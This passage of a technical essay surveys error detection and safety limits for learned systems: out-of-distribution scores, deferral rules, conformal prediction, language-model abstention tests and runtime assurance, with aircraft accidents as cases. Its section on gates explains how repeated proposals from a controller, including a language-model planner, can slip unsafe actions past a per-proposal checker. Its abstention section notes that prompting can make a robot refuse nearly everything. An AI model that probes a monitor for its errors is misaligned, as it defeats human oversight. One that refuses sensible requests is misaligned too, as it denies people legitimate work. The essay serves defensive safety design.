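The classifier converts the raw score *z*_c for each label *c* into a probability, *p*_c = exp(*z*_c) / Σ_j exp(*z*_j). The confidence score is the largest of these probabilities, and the system flags the input when this score is low. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that this simple score is still competitive with the best methods.

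The energy score adds up the exponentials of all the raw scores, takes the logarithm and changes the sign: *E* = −log Σ_c exp(*z*_c). Familiar inputs tend to produce large raw scores and therefore low energy, so an input with high energy is flagged as unfamiliar. Suppose a system with two labels gives them raw scores of 10 and 6 for one picture, and 4 and 0 for another. Confidence is 98.2 percent for both, because it depends only on the difference between the scores. The energies are about −10 and −4, so the second picture looks less familiar.

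The third score measures the input's distance from the training data. Just before computing the raw scores, the network represents the input as a list of numbers called features, *e*(*x*). Developers record the average features *μ*_c of the training examples with each label *c*, and a matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. The squared Mahalanobis distance is the smallest value, over all labels, of (*e*(*x*) − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − *μ*_c). It measures how far the input is from the nearest class average, relative to the features' normal variation. If features vary independently, a difference of 5 from the average adds 25 to the squared distance for a feature with a standard deviation of 1, but only 0.25 for one with a standard deviation of 10.

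### Disagreement between channels

A system can also process the same input through two independent channels, such as a camera and a radar, and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

Comparing two channels helps most when they fail on different inputs. Suppose each is wrong 1 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the second channel is right on 99 percent of the inputs that the first gets wrong, so comparing them exposes nearly all of the first channel's errors. If half of each channel's errors are the same wrong answer to the same input, the comparison exposes only about half. Comparing identical copies exposes none because they fail on the same inputs, which is why the backup for the UK's flight-planning system stopped at the same flight plan as the main system.

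With language models, the two channels can be two answers from one model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four models answer 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and the system abstained if they were not. This reduced errors for every model but also discarded some correct answers. The method can't detect a false answer that the model gives both times.

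### When to give a case up

A monitor that estimates the chance of error still needs a rule for when the system should refer a case to a person. The engineer C. K. Chow published one in 1970 for systems that can decline to answer. A short derivation extends it to cases where the reviewer can also make mistakes.

Let *e* be the system's chance of error on this case and *r* the reviewer's. Let an error cost *C* and a review cost *R*. If the system decides, the expected cost is *eC*. If the reviewer decides, it is *R* + *rC*, because someone pays for the review whatever happens and the reviewer may also be wrong. Referral is cheaper when

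*eC* > *R* + *rC*, which means *e* > *r* + *R*/*C*.

Suppose a reviewer errs in 2 percent of cases, each review costs 5 and each error costs 1,000. The system should then refer a case when its own chance of error is above a threshold of 0.02 + 5/1,000 = 2.5 percent. If that chance is 4 percent, the average cost is 40 if the system decides and 25 if the reviewer does, so the system should refer the case. If it is 1 percent, the system's average cost falls to 10 while the reviewer's stays at 25, so the system should decide.

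*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form of the same rule, which is to refer a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of calling the expert. The model's uncertainty alone is therefore not enough reason to refer. If the reviewer is wrong 10 percent of the time on smudged scans, the threshold for those scans is 10.5 percent, even if the reviewer's average error rate is 2 percent. The threshold also changes when a reviewer improves or tires. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) analyses this situation by letting the expert's reliability vary with time.

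Applying the rule requires knowing *e*. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) calls the ideal rule a theoretical construct, because real systems have only estimates of these probabilities. Each wrong referral decision adds a loss proportional to the gap between the two error rates, so the loss is small for a case near the threshold and large when the system keeps a case it is almost sure to get wrong.

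### Coverage and selective risk

For a system that can decline cases, coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a classifier answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 24 of them wrong, its coverage is 80 percent and its selective risk is 3 percent. Raising the threshold for answering lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk too.

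*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real systems with a perfect ordering, in which the system declines the cases it would get wrong before any it would get right. A classifier that is right on 90 percent of cases could then answer that 90 percent with no errors. At 80 percent coverage, the classifier with 24 errors is three percentage points less accurate than it would be with a perfect ordering.

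The analysis attributes such gaps to several sources, including inputs that nobody could label with certainty, weak models, poor ranking of cases, and changes in the data. Calibration, a popular fix, adjusts confidence so that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right about 90 percent of the time, but it does little to improve the ranking. If it lowers every 95 to 90 and every 90 to 80, the cases stay in the same order, so the system abstains on the same ones at any given coverage. Calibration does matter for the cost rule, because a threshold of 2.5 percent is meaningful only if the estimates are real probabilities.

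### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose the target is 90 percent and developers have 999 labelled cases that the model did not train on.

1. For each case they compute a score that is high when the model gave the true label a low probability.
2. They sort the scores and note the 900th smallest.
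3. For a new case, the system outputs every label whose score would be no higher than that value.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 999, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. That score therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 900, and when it is, the set contains the true label. A natural policy is to act when the set has one label and refer the case when it has several.

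The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model may meet it with sets too large to be useful, as *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 100 of 1,000 sets omit the correct label, and all 100 are among the 500 sets with a single label, the system is right on only 80 percent of the cases where it acts alone. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) finds that the guarantee does not hold for each class of image separately, so it can fail when the mix of diagnoses changes.

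The main assumption is exchangeability, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same under any reordering. In practice, only its position in the sequence distinguishes the new case from the old ones. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (Correia and Louizos, 2025) describes this condition as hard to verify and often violated. It is least likely to hold for an edge case that has never occurred before.

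In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Chorok Lee (2026) used the COVID-19 pandemic to test conformal prediction. Lee trained models for eight supply-chain tasks on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on data from February to July, and tested them on later data. The prediction sets were meant to contain the truth 90 percent of the time, but their actual coverage ranged from 12 to 100 percent.

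### Rare cases and false alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose 1 case in 10,000 is outside what the system was built for, and that the detector catches 95 percent of these while raising false alarms on 5 percent of ordinary cases. Per million cases, the numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 outside cases | 95 | 5 |
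| 999,900 ordinary cases | about 50,000 | about 950,000 |

Only about one alarm in 530 is real. Someone who reviews them all will see hundreds of ordinary cases between real ones, which makes the real ones harder to notice.

If the system is always wrong on outside cases and always right on ordinary ones, the chance of error after an alarm is about 0.19 percent, far below the cost rule's 2.5 percent threshold. Reviewing every alarm would prevent about 93 errors, but a reviewer with a 2 percent error rate would introduce about 1,000 new ones among the ordinary cases. To reach the threshold, the detector would have to catch the same 95 cases with a false-alarm rate of about 0.37 percent.

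If outside cases are more common, at 1 in 100, the same detector catches 9,500 of them per million cases and raises about 49,500 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in six is real. A detector may therefore be useful when a hospital installs a new scanner but not in an ordinary week.

### What theory says about detection

A detector has to distinguish familiar inputs from outside ones after training only on familiar ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of their 2022 conference paper, examines when this is possible. It defines detection as learnable if some algorithm's performance approaches the best achievable as its training data grow, whichever of the permitted kinds of outside input it later receives.

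Detecting outside inputs is not learnable when they can overlap with familiar ones without restriction. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers from 0 to 10, and outside inputs range from 8 to 12 in one case and from −2 to 2 in another. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they are identical in both cases and the algorithm produces the same detector. But the best place to draw the line differs, so the detector can't be close to the best in both.

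Some impossibility results hold even when familiar and outside inputs never overlap. But detection is learnable in some cases, such as when outside images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

This result does not rule out useful detection, because a detector can fall far short of the best achievable performance and still be worth having. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) also shows that several of the negative results become positive under a less demanding definition of learning, though some cases remain unlearnable even without overlap.

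### The "wrong questions" critique

Li and colleagues argue that these detectors do not directly measure whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. A confidence score measures whether the model is unsure which known label to choose, and a distance score measures whether the input's features look unusual. A network that learned only to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane "dog" with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features the network uses to identify dogs.

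The experiments show both kinds of failure. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, because the network had not been trained to tell them apart. The distance score ranked a random familiar picture as more familiar than a random dog only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Confidence scores also flagged familiar pictures that contained several objects, because more than one label was right.

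They also tested 14 image models with thresholds that let 95 percent of familiar pictures pass. On average, scores based on the model's outputs, including confidence and energy, missed more than 60 percent of outside pictures. In the base-rate example, a detector with that miss rate would catch fewer than 40 outside cases per million instead of 95, with the same 50,000 false alarms. A language classifier missed over 90 percent of the examples from two other text collections.

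Several obvious remedies helped less than one might hope:

- Training several networks and measuring how much they differ becomes less useful as familiar data accumulate, because the networks converge on the same answers.
- Training on examples of outside inputs improved detection on most tests. But it cut accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar objects in altered conditions, such as noisy pictures.
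- An extra label for "anything else" worked only for outside inputs like those in training. A network that learned this label from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as outside, but not hamsters and mice.
- Larger models trained on more data improved slowly. Even the largest left over 5 percent of error that no method using its features could remove.

Li and colleagues conclude that developers should often aim for systems that handle altered inputs well, instead of systems that only flag them. *OODBench* (2026) suggests that this handling also has room for improvement. A Gemini model answered 91.9 percent of questions about ordinary images correctly, but only 75.9 and 66.8 percent for two out-of-distribution sets. Asking it to reason step by step raised its score on ordinary images to 96.3 percent, but its score on the first out-of-distribution set rose only to 78.3 percent.

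Benchmark scores may also overstate how well detectors work. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) observes that tests commonly specify in advance which data count as familiar and which as unfamiliar. A good score then shows that a detector can separate those two sets of data, but the next unexpected input on a road may resemble neither.

### Whether language models know when to abstain

A language model can decline a question by writing that it does not know, so some developers hope that the model can serve as its own monitor. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of them unanswerable. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24 percent on average,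 and models sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that the internal states of reasoning models carry information about whether a problem is solvable, even when the models answer an unsolvable one.

The way developers score models is part of the cause. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only help. They propose stating the scoring in the question, with 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. A model then scores best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*, as in the reject rule, but no reviewer handles the questions it declines.

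In tests, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all abstained more as *t* rose, so the instruction had some effect. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, each scored lower than it would have by abstaining from every question.

More abstention doesn't prove that a model is weighing the stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models at *t* = 0.75. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20 to 91 percent. With that line in place, raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention but reduced it by less than one percentage point, so the models were responding to the wording and hardly at all to the value of *t*.

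Moon also moved the threshold outside the model. A program asked the model whether its own answer was correct, adjusted the resulting probability using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the adjusted probability exceeded *t*. This did better than the "I abstain" line at *t* = 0.5 when the adjustment and the test used the same questions. When the two used different collections of trivia questions, the external threshold did worse than the line at *t* = 0.75 because the new data did not resemble the old, which is also a problem for conformal prediction.

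Failing to abstain matters more when the model controls a machine. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested models that plan robots' actions on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out, such as "Put the keyboard inside the cup". The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on 39.0 percent of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, abstained on 16.5 percent. The models abstained most often when the object was missing, 41.3 percent of the time. When several objects fitted the description, the models abstained only 2.6 percent of the time and otherwise tended to pick one.

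Moon found that prompting Gemini Robotics with instructions and examples that encouraged abstention raised its abstention rate from 18.2 to 93.6 percent on a subset of 1,000 tasks. But every task in the benchmark called for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100 percent. This is a reason to also test how often the same prompt makes a robot refuse sensible requests.

*PhantomBench* (2026) finds that a model's behaviour on concepts that do not exist reliably indicates its behaviour on rare real ones. Developers could therefore use invented concepts to measure part of this weakness before deployment. The models in all these studies are no longer the newest, so the percentages may differ for newer models.

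### Catching only the dangerous cases

Defenders of detection can reply that a monitor needs to catch only the inputs that would lead to a serious error, not everything new. If a driving system handles a strange-looking lorry well, the monitor does no harm by failing to flag it.

In Lee's pandemic data, standard tests for changed data raised an alarm on all eight tasks, yet one task lost 0.1 percentage points of coverage and another lost 77. A monitor that shut down every system whose data had changed would have stopped some that still worked.

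Checking only the cases that could cause serious harm also eases the base-rate problem. Suppose that only 10,000 of the million cases could do so, and that these include 40 of the 100 outside cases. The detector then catches 38 of the 40 and raises about 500 false alarms, so one alarm in 14 is real. Under the earlier assumptions, each alarm means a 7 percent chance of error, which justifies a review. This works if designers can identify the potentially harmful situations beforehand. For a drug pump, a very high dose is an obvious example. It is harder for a car, since almost any object ahead might be a person.

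A monitor for dangerous cases must also predict errors on inputs unlike those the system has seen, where the available scores are least reliable. In Lee's worst-affected tasks, the models became more confident as they failed, so a confidence threshold would have missed the errors. Lee found a better warning sign in how heavily a model relied on a single input feature. This measure predicted the size of the loss well for one family of models but much less well for neural networks, and it wrongly flagged two of the eight tasks.

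Some dangerous cases produce signs that a simple monitor could detect. In Tempe, Uber's software changed the label it gave Elaine Herzberg twice while the car still had ample room to stop. A monitor that counted label changes could have raised an alarm without recognising a pedestrian. Whether it would have been usable depends on how often labels also changed on uneventful drives.

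## Fixed limits placed around a learned system

Step 3 of the argument is that something can hold the system within bounds or bring it to a safe state. Bounds are useful partly because they still apply when a detector misses an unfamiliar input.

Engineers mostly want such limits for high-performing controllers that they can't fully verify. In April 2026, a prototype of the YFQ-42, an uncrewed US combat aircraft, crashed because of a glitch in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Runtime assurance is the general name for methods that let an unproven controller run while a simpler, proven component restrains it.

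### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known form of runtime assurance, the Simplex architecture, in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation from Sha's group, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the combined system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any item. A checker then reads the result once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the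 fast program does, and would still be correct if a person did the fast sorting.

A steering command is harder to check than the order of a sorted list, so Simplex checks only whether a simple backup controller could still return the machine to safety after the command is carried out.

1. The capable, unverified controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the machine would reach if it carried out the command.
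3. If the safe controller could recover from that state, the monitor lets the command through, even if it is a poor one.
4. If not, the monitor discards the command and gives control to the safe controller.
5. The capable controller gets control back once the machine is well inside the region from which recovery is possible.

The words "well inside" matter in step 5 because, as Nesti and colleagues warn, alternating between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable. One remedy is to set a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it away, so that the machine does not switch repeatedly between controllers at the boundary.

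Finding the recoverable region is the hard part of the design. For simple machines, engineers look for a Lyapunov function *V*(*x*), a quantity like energy that is zero at the target state and falls whenever the safe controller is running. If *V* starts below some value *c*, it stays below *c*. Engineers choose *c* so that every state with *V*(*x*) ≤ *c* is physically acceptable, and the monitor switches to the safe controller before *V* reaches *c*. Nesti and colleagues used this method for a pole that a motor balances upright on a rotating arm. For their rover they used plain limits instead, because they could not easily write equations that included every danger.

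For the arrangement to work, Sha writes, engineers must verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the switch, that the simple part runs in time, and that it works correctly despite all the faults the design is meant to tolerate. Nesti and colleagues addressed the first two requirements by running the neural network and the safety functions in separate virtual machines on one chip. If the network's virtual machine crashes, responds late or is hacked, the safety functions can still take over.

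The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. Under Sha's principle, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle. Sha also applies the idea to a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. The patient is the unverifiable component and may press the button at the wrong time, so the pump has to be safe even then.

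### A stopping-distance example

Suppose a learned controller is driving a vehicle at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The safe controller can only brake, at 6 m/s², and switching to it takes 0.2 seconds. The vehicle covers 15 × 0.2 = 3 metres before braking starts and 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore start the switch before the gap falls below 21.75 metres.

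This rule is simple enough to prove correct, but the proof applies to the true gap, and the monitor has only a measurement of it. If the sensor reads 22 metres when the true gap is 17, the rule allows the vehicle to continue. Even if the safe controller takes over at that moment, the vehicle has only 14 metres left for braking after the delay. It hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 6 × 14), or about 7.5 m/s, which is half its original speed, even though the monitor applied the rule exactly.

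Allowing for errors makes the limit stricter. If the sensor can overstate the gap by 5 metres, the monitor has to act at a reading of 26.75 metres. If readings also come only twice a second, the vehicle can travel 7.5 metres between them, which raises the threshold to 34.25 metres.

Designers can also calculate a safe speed from the distance at which a sensor is certain to detect obstacles. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses a lidar-based detector with a geometric proof that it finds any obstacle taller than *kx* + *b* at distance *x*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If the detector were certain to find the obstacles that matter at 40 metres, for example, the vehicle above could safely drive at up to about 20.7 m/s. The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and assumes that the sensors are working.

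### Safety filters and shields

Simplex replaces the capable controller entirely when it intervenes. A safety filter instead changes the proposed command as little as possible. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a common kind, the control barrier function. Engineers define a function *b*(*x*) that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The machine moves according to *ẋ* = *f*(*x*) + *G*(*x*)*u*, where *u* is the command. The filter picks the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

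∇*b*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *G*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −α(*b*(*x*)).

The left side is the rate at which *b* changes. The function α is zero when *b* is zero and grows with *b*, so the machine is allowed to approach the boundary quickly when it is far away but only slowly when it is close.

For a car approaching a wall, let *b* be its distance from the wall minus a minimum distance, in metres, and let α(*b*) = *b*/2. The condition then becomes a speed limit of *b*/2 metres per second. When *b* is 20, the limit is 10 m/s, so the filter leaves a proposed speed of 8 m/s unchanged and reduces 12 m/s to 10 m/s. When *b* is 10, the limit is 5 m/s.

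This filter assumes that the car can always slow down as fast as the rule requires. A car that follows the limit exactly has to decelerate, in m/s², at half its speed in m/s. At 14 m/s it needs 7 m/s², which is more than the brakes in the stopping-distance example can provide. *Physical AI* lists the conditions for the guarantee as including feasible commands, a safe starting state, an accurate model of the machine's motion, and consistent timing. A filter also needs a fallback for when it can't find an acceptable command.

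Some filters avoid these formulas by simulating a backup manoeuvre and accepting a command only if the backup would still work afterwards. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three such methods. A single backup may not suit all conditions; hard braking, for example, works less well on ice. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) therefore simulates several backups at once and chooses the one that leaves the most freedom to follow the original command. Its tests included a simulated car on a road that suddenly became slippery, and real robots among moving people and obstacles.

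In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, engineers often call a fixed limit a shield. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues introduced the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. It can also work during training, when the learner tries actions almost at random.

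Engineers compute a shield by working backwards from unsafe states. They mark every unsafe state, then every state from which no action is sure to avoid a marked one, and repeat until there are no new states to mark. Suppose a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge per step and must never run flat away from its charger. Working backwards marks every state in which the robot has fewer units of charge than steps to the charger. If the robot is four steps away with five units left, the shield blocks a step further out, because it would leave the robot five steps away with four units. The method is exact for this toy problem, but its guarantee covers only the dangers in the model. If the floor is rough and a step sometimes uses two units, the robot can still run flat.

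### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a limit of this kind since 2014, but around human pilots. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes over to prevent a pilot from flying a working aircraft into the ground. This can happen when a fighter pilot loses consciousness in a hard turn, becomes disoriented or concentrates too much on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

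The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a profile of the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, when the two touch, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft has cleared the ground. The pilot does not have to do anything, but can override the system.

The system's designers ranked its priorities in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions came last because pilots who fly low on purpose would not accept a system that kept interrupting them. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, says the system should activate only when needed to prevent a ground collision, so it waits until the last instant.

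Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The page is undated, but both counts are one higher than those in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would start fitting the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, and NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* reported in December 2026 that Israel would soon fit it to its F-16s.

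These saves are good evidence because an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot has few other ways to recover. Deciding what counts as a save still takes care. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes an instructor, O'Sullivan, who watched a student's F-16 pull out of a dive and could not tell at first whether the system or the student had pulled it out. The cockpit display recording later showed that the student had passed out and the system had engaged.

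A count of saves leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it is not a success rate. The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of crashes of this kind, but that figure is an estimate of the system's capability rather than a result measured in service.

The system also has an easier task than a self-driving car because the ground does not move, engineers can map it in advance, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. The system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, so it does not need to recognise what is ahead, but it cannot avoid an obstacle that is missing from the database.

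### Qantas flight 72

A limit that can override a pilot can also cause an emergency. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, suddenly pitched down while cruising at 37,000 feet. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found that at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously.

The aircraft had built-in protection against stalling. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. If the measured angle became too high, the flight computers pushed the nose down. One of the aircraft's three units for measuring this angle had begun to send brief false spikes, some of them around 50 degrees.

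The designers had anticipated spikes. The computers normally averaged the values from two of the three units. If either value differed too much from the middle value of the three, the computers ignored the new data and used the last good average for 1.2 seconds before returning to the current data. This handled a single spike well, but if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it. The stall protection, which was working correctly, then responded to the false angle.

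The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours in which this weakness had made an A330 or the related A340 pitch down. As with the UK's flight-planning failure, long use without a known failure had not exposed the system to the combination of conditions that triggered one. The fault lay in the rule for combining the three units' values, because two units were still sending correct values and the information needed to reject the spike was available. Airbus later redesigned the logic.

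### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had a weaker design, in which an automatic trim function called MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. Boeing added MCAS so that the aircraft would handle acceptably at high angles of attack. MCAS was involved in the crashes of 2018 and 2019. In the first, Lion Air flight 610, the sensor it used read about 21 degrees too high.

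MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail for up to about ten seconds at a time. The pilots could stop it with switches on the control column, but MCAS started again if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after they released the switches. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. The two accidents killed 346 people.

MCAS could therefore keep repeating its correction, with no limit on the total. Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed the software to compare both sensors and to switch MCAS off if they disagreed by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes high, and it can't move the tail further than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the column.

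When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which, so the natural response is to switch the function off. Boeing could accept this because the aircraft can fly without MCAS. A car that switched off its collision limit whenever two sensors disagreed would lose the protection in the confusing situations where it was most likely to need it.

These accidents weaken the claim that a simple, fixed limit is safe because engineers can check it. Engineers can check that the limit follows its rule, but they also have to examine where its numbers come from and how much damage it can do when one is wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) makes a similar point about learned systems. A filter can fail along with the planner it supervises if both use the same corrupted camera stream or map.

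### When the controller behind the gate changes

In runtime assurance, the safety argument is about the limit placed around a learned controller. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that developers can therefore retrain or replace the controller without repeating the argument, but only with some kinds of gate (a check that every proposed action has to pass).

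If a gate tests each proposal separately and wrongly approves 5 percent of unsafe ones, a controller that makes one unsafe proposal and accepts the answer has a 5 percent chance of getting it through. A new controller, even one that is not malicious, might respond to a rejection by trying something else. If it makes ten unsafe proposals and the gate's errors are independent, the chance that the same gate approves at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With 50 proposals, it is about 92 percent.

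The size of the effect depends on how the errors are related. Extra attempts add nothing if the gate makes the same mistake on every proposal, but ten attempts raise the chance from 5 to 50 percent if no two errors ever coincide. Developers who don't know how the errors are related can't rely on the 5 percent figure.

The remedy is for the gate to define the whole set of permitted actions before the controller chooses one. Engineers then bound the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. If that probability is 1 percent, even a controller that searches for the gate's mistakes has at most a 1 percent chance of getting an unsafe action through at that step. Wan and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for a bound that holds for every controller. For the whole system to stay safe over time, the fallback must also work and the controller must have no way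 around the gate, such as a rule that relaxes the check whenever the controller reports high confidence.

When the controller behind such a gate is poor, the gate rejects more of its actions, so the system uses its fallback more often and gets less done.

### What the gate cannot observe

The gate usually has to estimate the machine's situation from incomplete data. Wan and colleagues show that when two situations look alike but require different decisions, no gate can be both safe and useful. Let *a* be the chance that it permits an action in the situation where the action is unsafe, and *b* the chance that it blocks the same action in the situation where it is safe. Let *d* measure how well the data distinguish the two situations, from 0 if they look identical to 1 if they can always be told apart. Then

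*a* + *b* + *d* ≥ 1.

Suppose a vehicle in fog must distinguish a clear road from one with a stopped lorry, and *d* is 0.1. If the gate is allowed to let the vehicle continue on at most 5 percent of roads with a stopped lorry, it must stop the vehicle on at least 85 percent of clear roads. A better-designed gate can't avoid this trade-off, because the limit comes from the data.

The designers can instead rule out one of the situations in advance, for instance by running the vehicle only on a closed track where nothing can stop in its path. They can permit only actions that are safe in both situations, such as driving slowly enough to stop within the visible distance. Or they can use the fallback.

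Combining measurements can also create false confidence. If 13 independent measurements each have a range that contains the true value 95 percent of the time, all 13 ranges contain their true values only 51 percent of the time.

The paper recommends making the check deterministic and using statistics only to estimate the situation. The check then adds no errors of its own, and engineers can concentrate on the estimate, which was the part that failed on the Qantas flight.

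### Limits around language model planners

Developers now use language models and related models to plan what vehicles and robots should do. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose using these models to help describe the scene and draft plans, but never to control the machine directly. Each part's output would include its meaning and level of certainty, or would be "unknown" when the part's assumptions fail. A Simplex layer with a monitor and a verified safe controller would surround the whole system. The paper is a research agenda, so it does not measure how much safer such a system would be.

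The engineering company MSBAI has built a system on a similar principle. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes learned models that propose actions, a rules engine that checks each important action against hard limits, and validated physics software that makes the final decision. No benefit elsewhere can outweigh a broken limit. In one test, the system raised the share of successful airflow simulations on unfamiliar aircraft shapes from under 1 percent to 74 percent. This result is evidence that the system can do engineering work, but it does not show how many dangerous actions the limits stop.

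A planner can also fail in ways that a physical limit does not cover. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands that made it skip a checkpoint, enter a forbidden area or run out of its travel budget. A Simplex monitor that checked only for driving dangers detected none of these faults, and the car completed 44 percent of its missions, the same as with no protection. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still finish its mission raised this to 73 percent and cut the share of runs that entered a forbidden area from 31 to 15 percent. The planner in the main test followed written rules, but a language model could issue the same commands.

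Even the improved monitor needed someone to specify the checkpoints and forbidden areas. Household instructions are harder to turn into numbers. A robot can obey every limit on speed and force while putting a metal bowl in a microwave. According to *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026), one of the main unsolved problems is translating a broad protection into a physical constraint that a filter can check. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) notes that a barrier function does not check whether a proposed action makes sense or whether the estimate of the robot's state is valid.

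*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a filter to adapt to constraints written in ordinary language. The filter covers more situations than a fixed list, but it also has to learn how to interpret the words. It may be useful, but it is not strictly a hard limit, because nobody can check every boundary it will enforce.

The result about repeated proposals also applies to language models, because developers commonly let a model try again after a rejection, or generate many plans and keep one that passes. If the gate is a second model that judges plans one at a time, its error rate on single plans can greatly understate the risk that a bad plan will pass.

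### Needless stops

The main objection to tight limits is that they often intervene when nothing is wrong. In the stopping-distance example, the vehicle needs 21.75 metres to stop on a dry road with an accurate sensor. A limit that also allows for a wet road, with braking at 4 m/s², and a 5-metre sensor error has to act at about 36 metres. On a dry road with an accurate sensor, it therefore intervenes about 14 metres earlier than necessary, perhaps for an obstacle that the vehicle was about to steer around.

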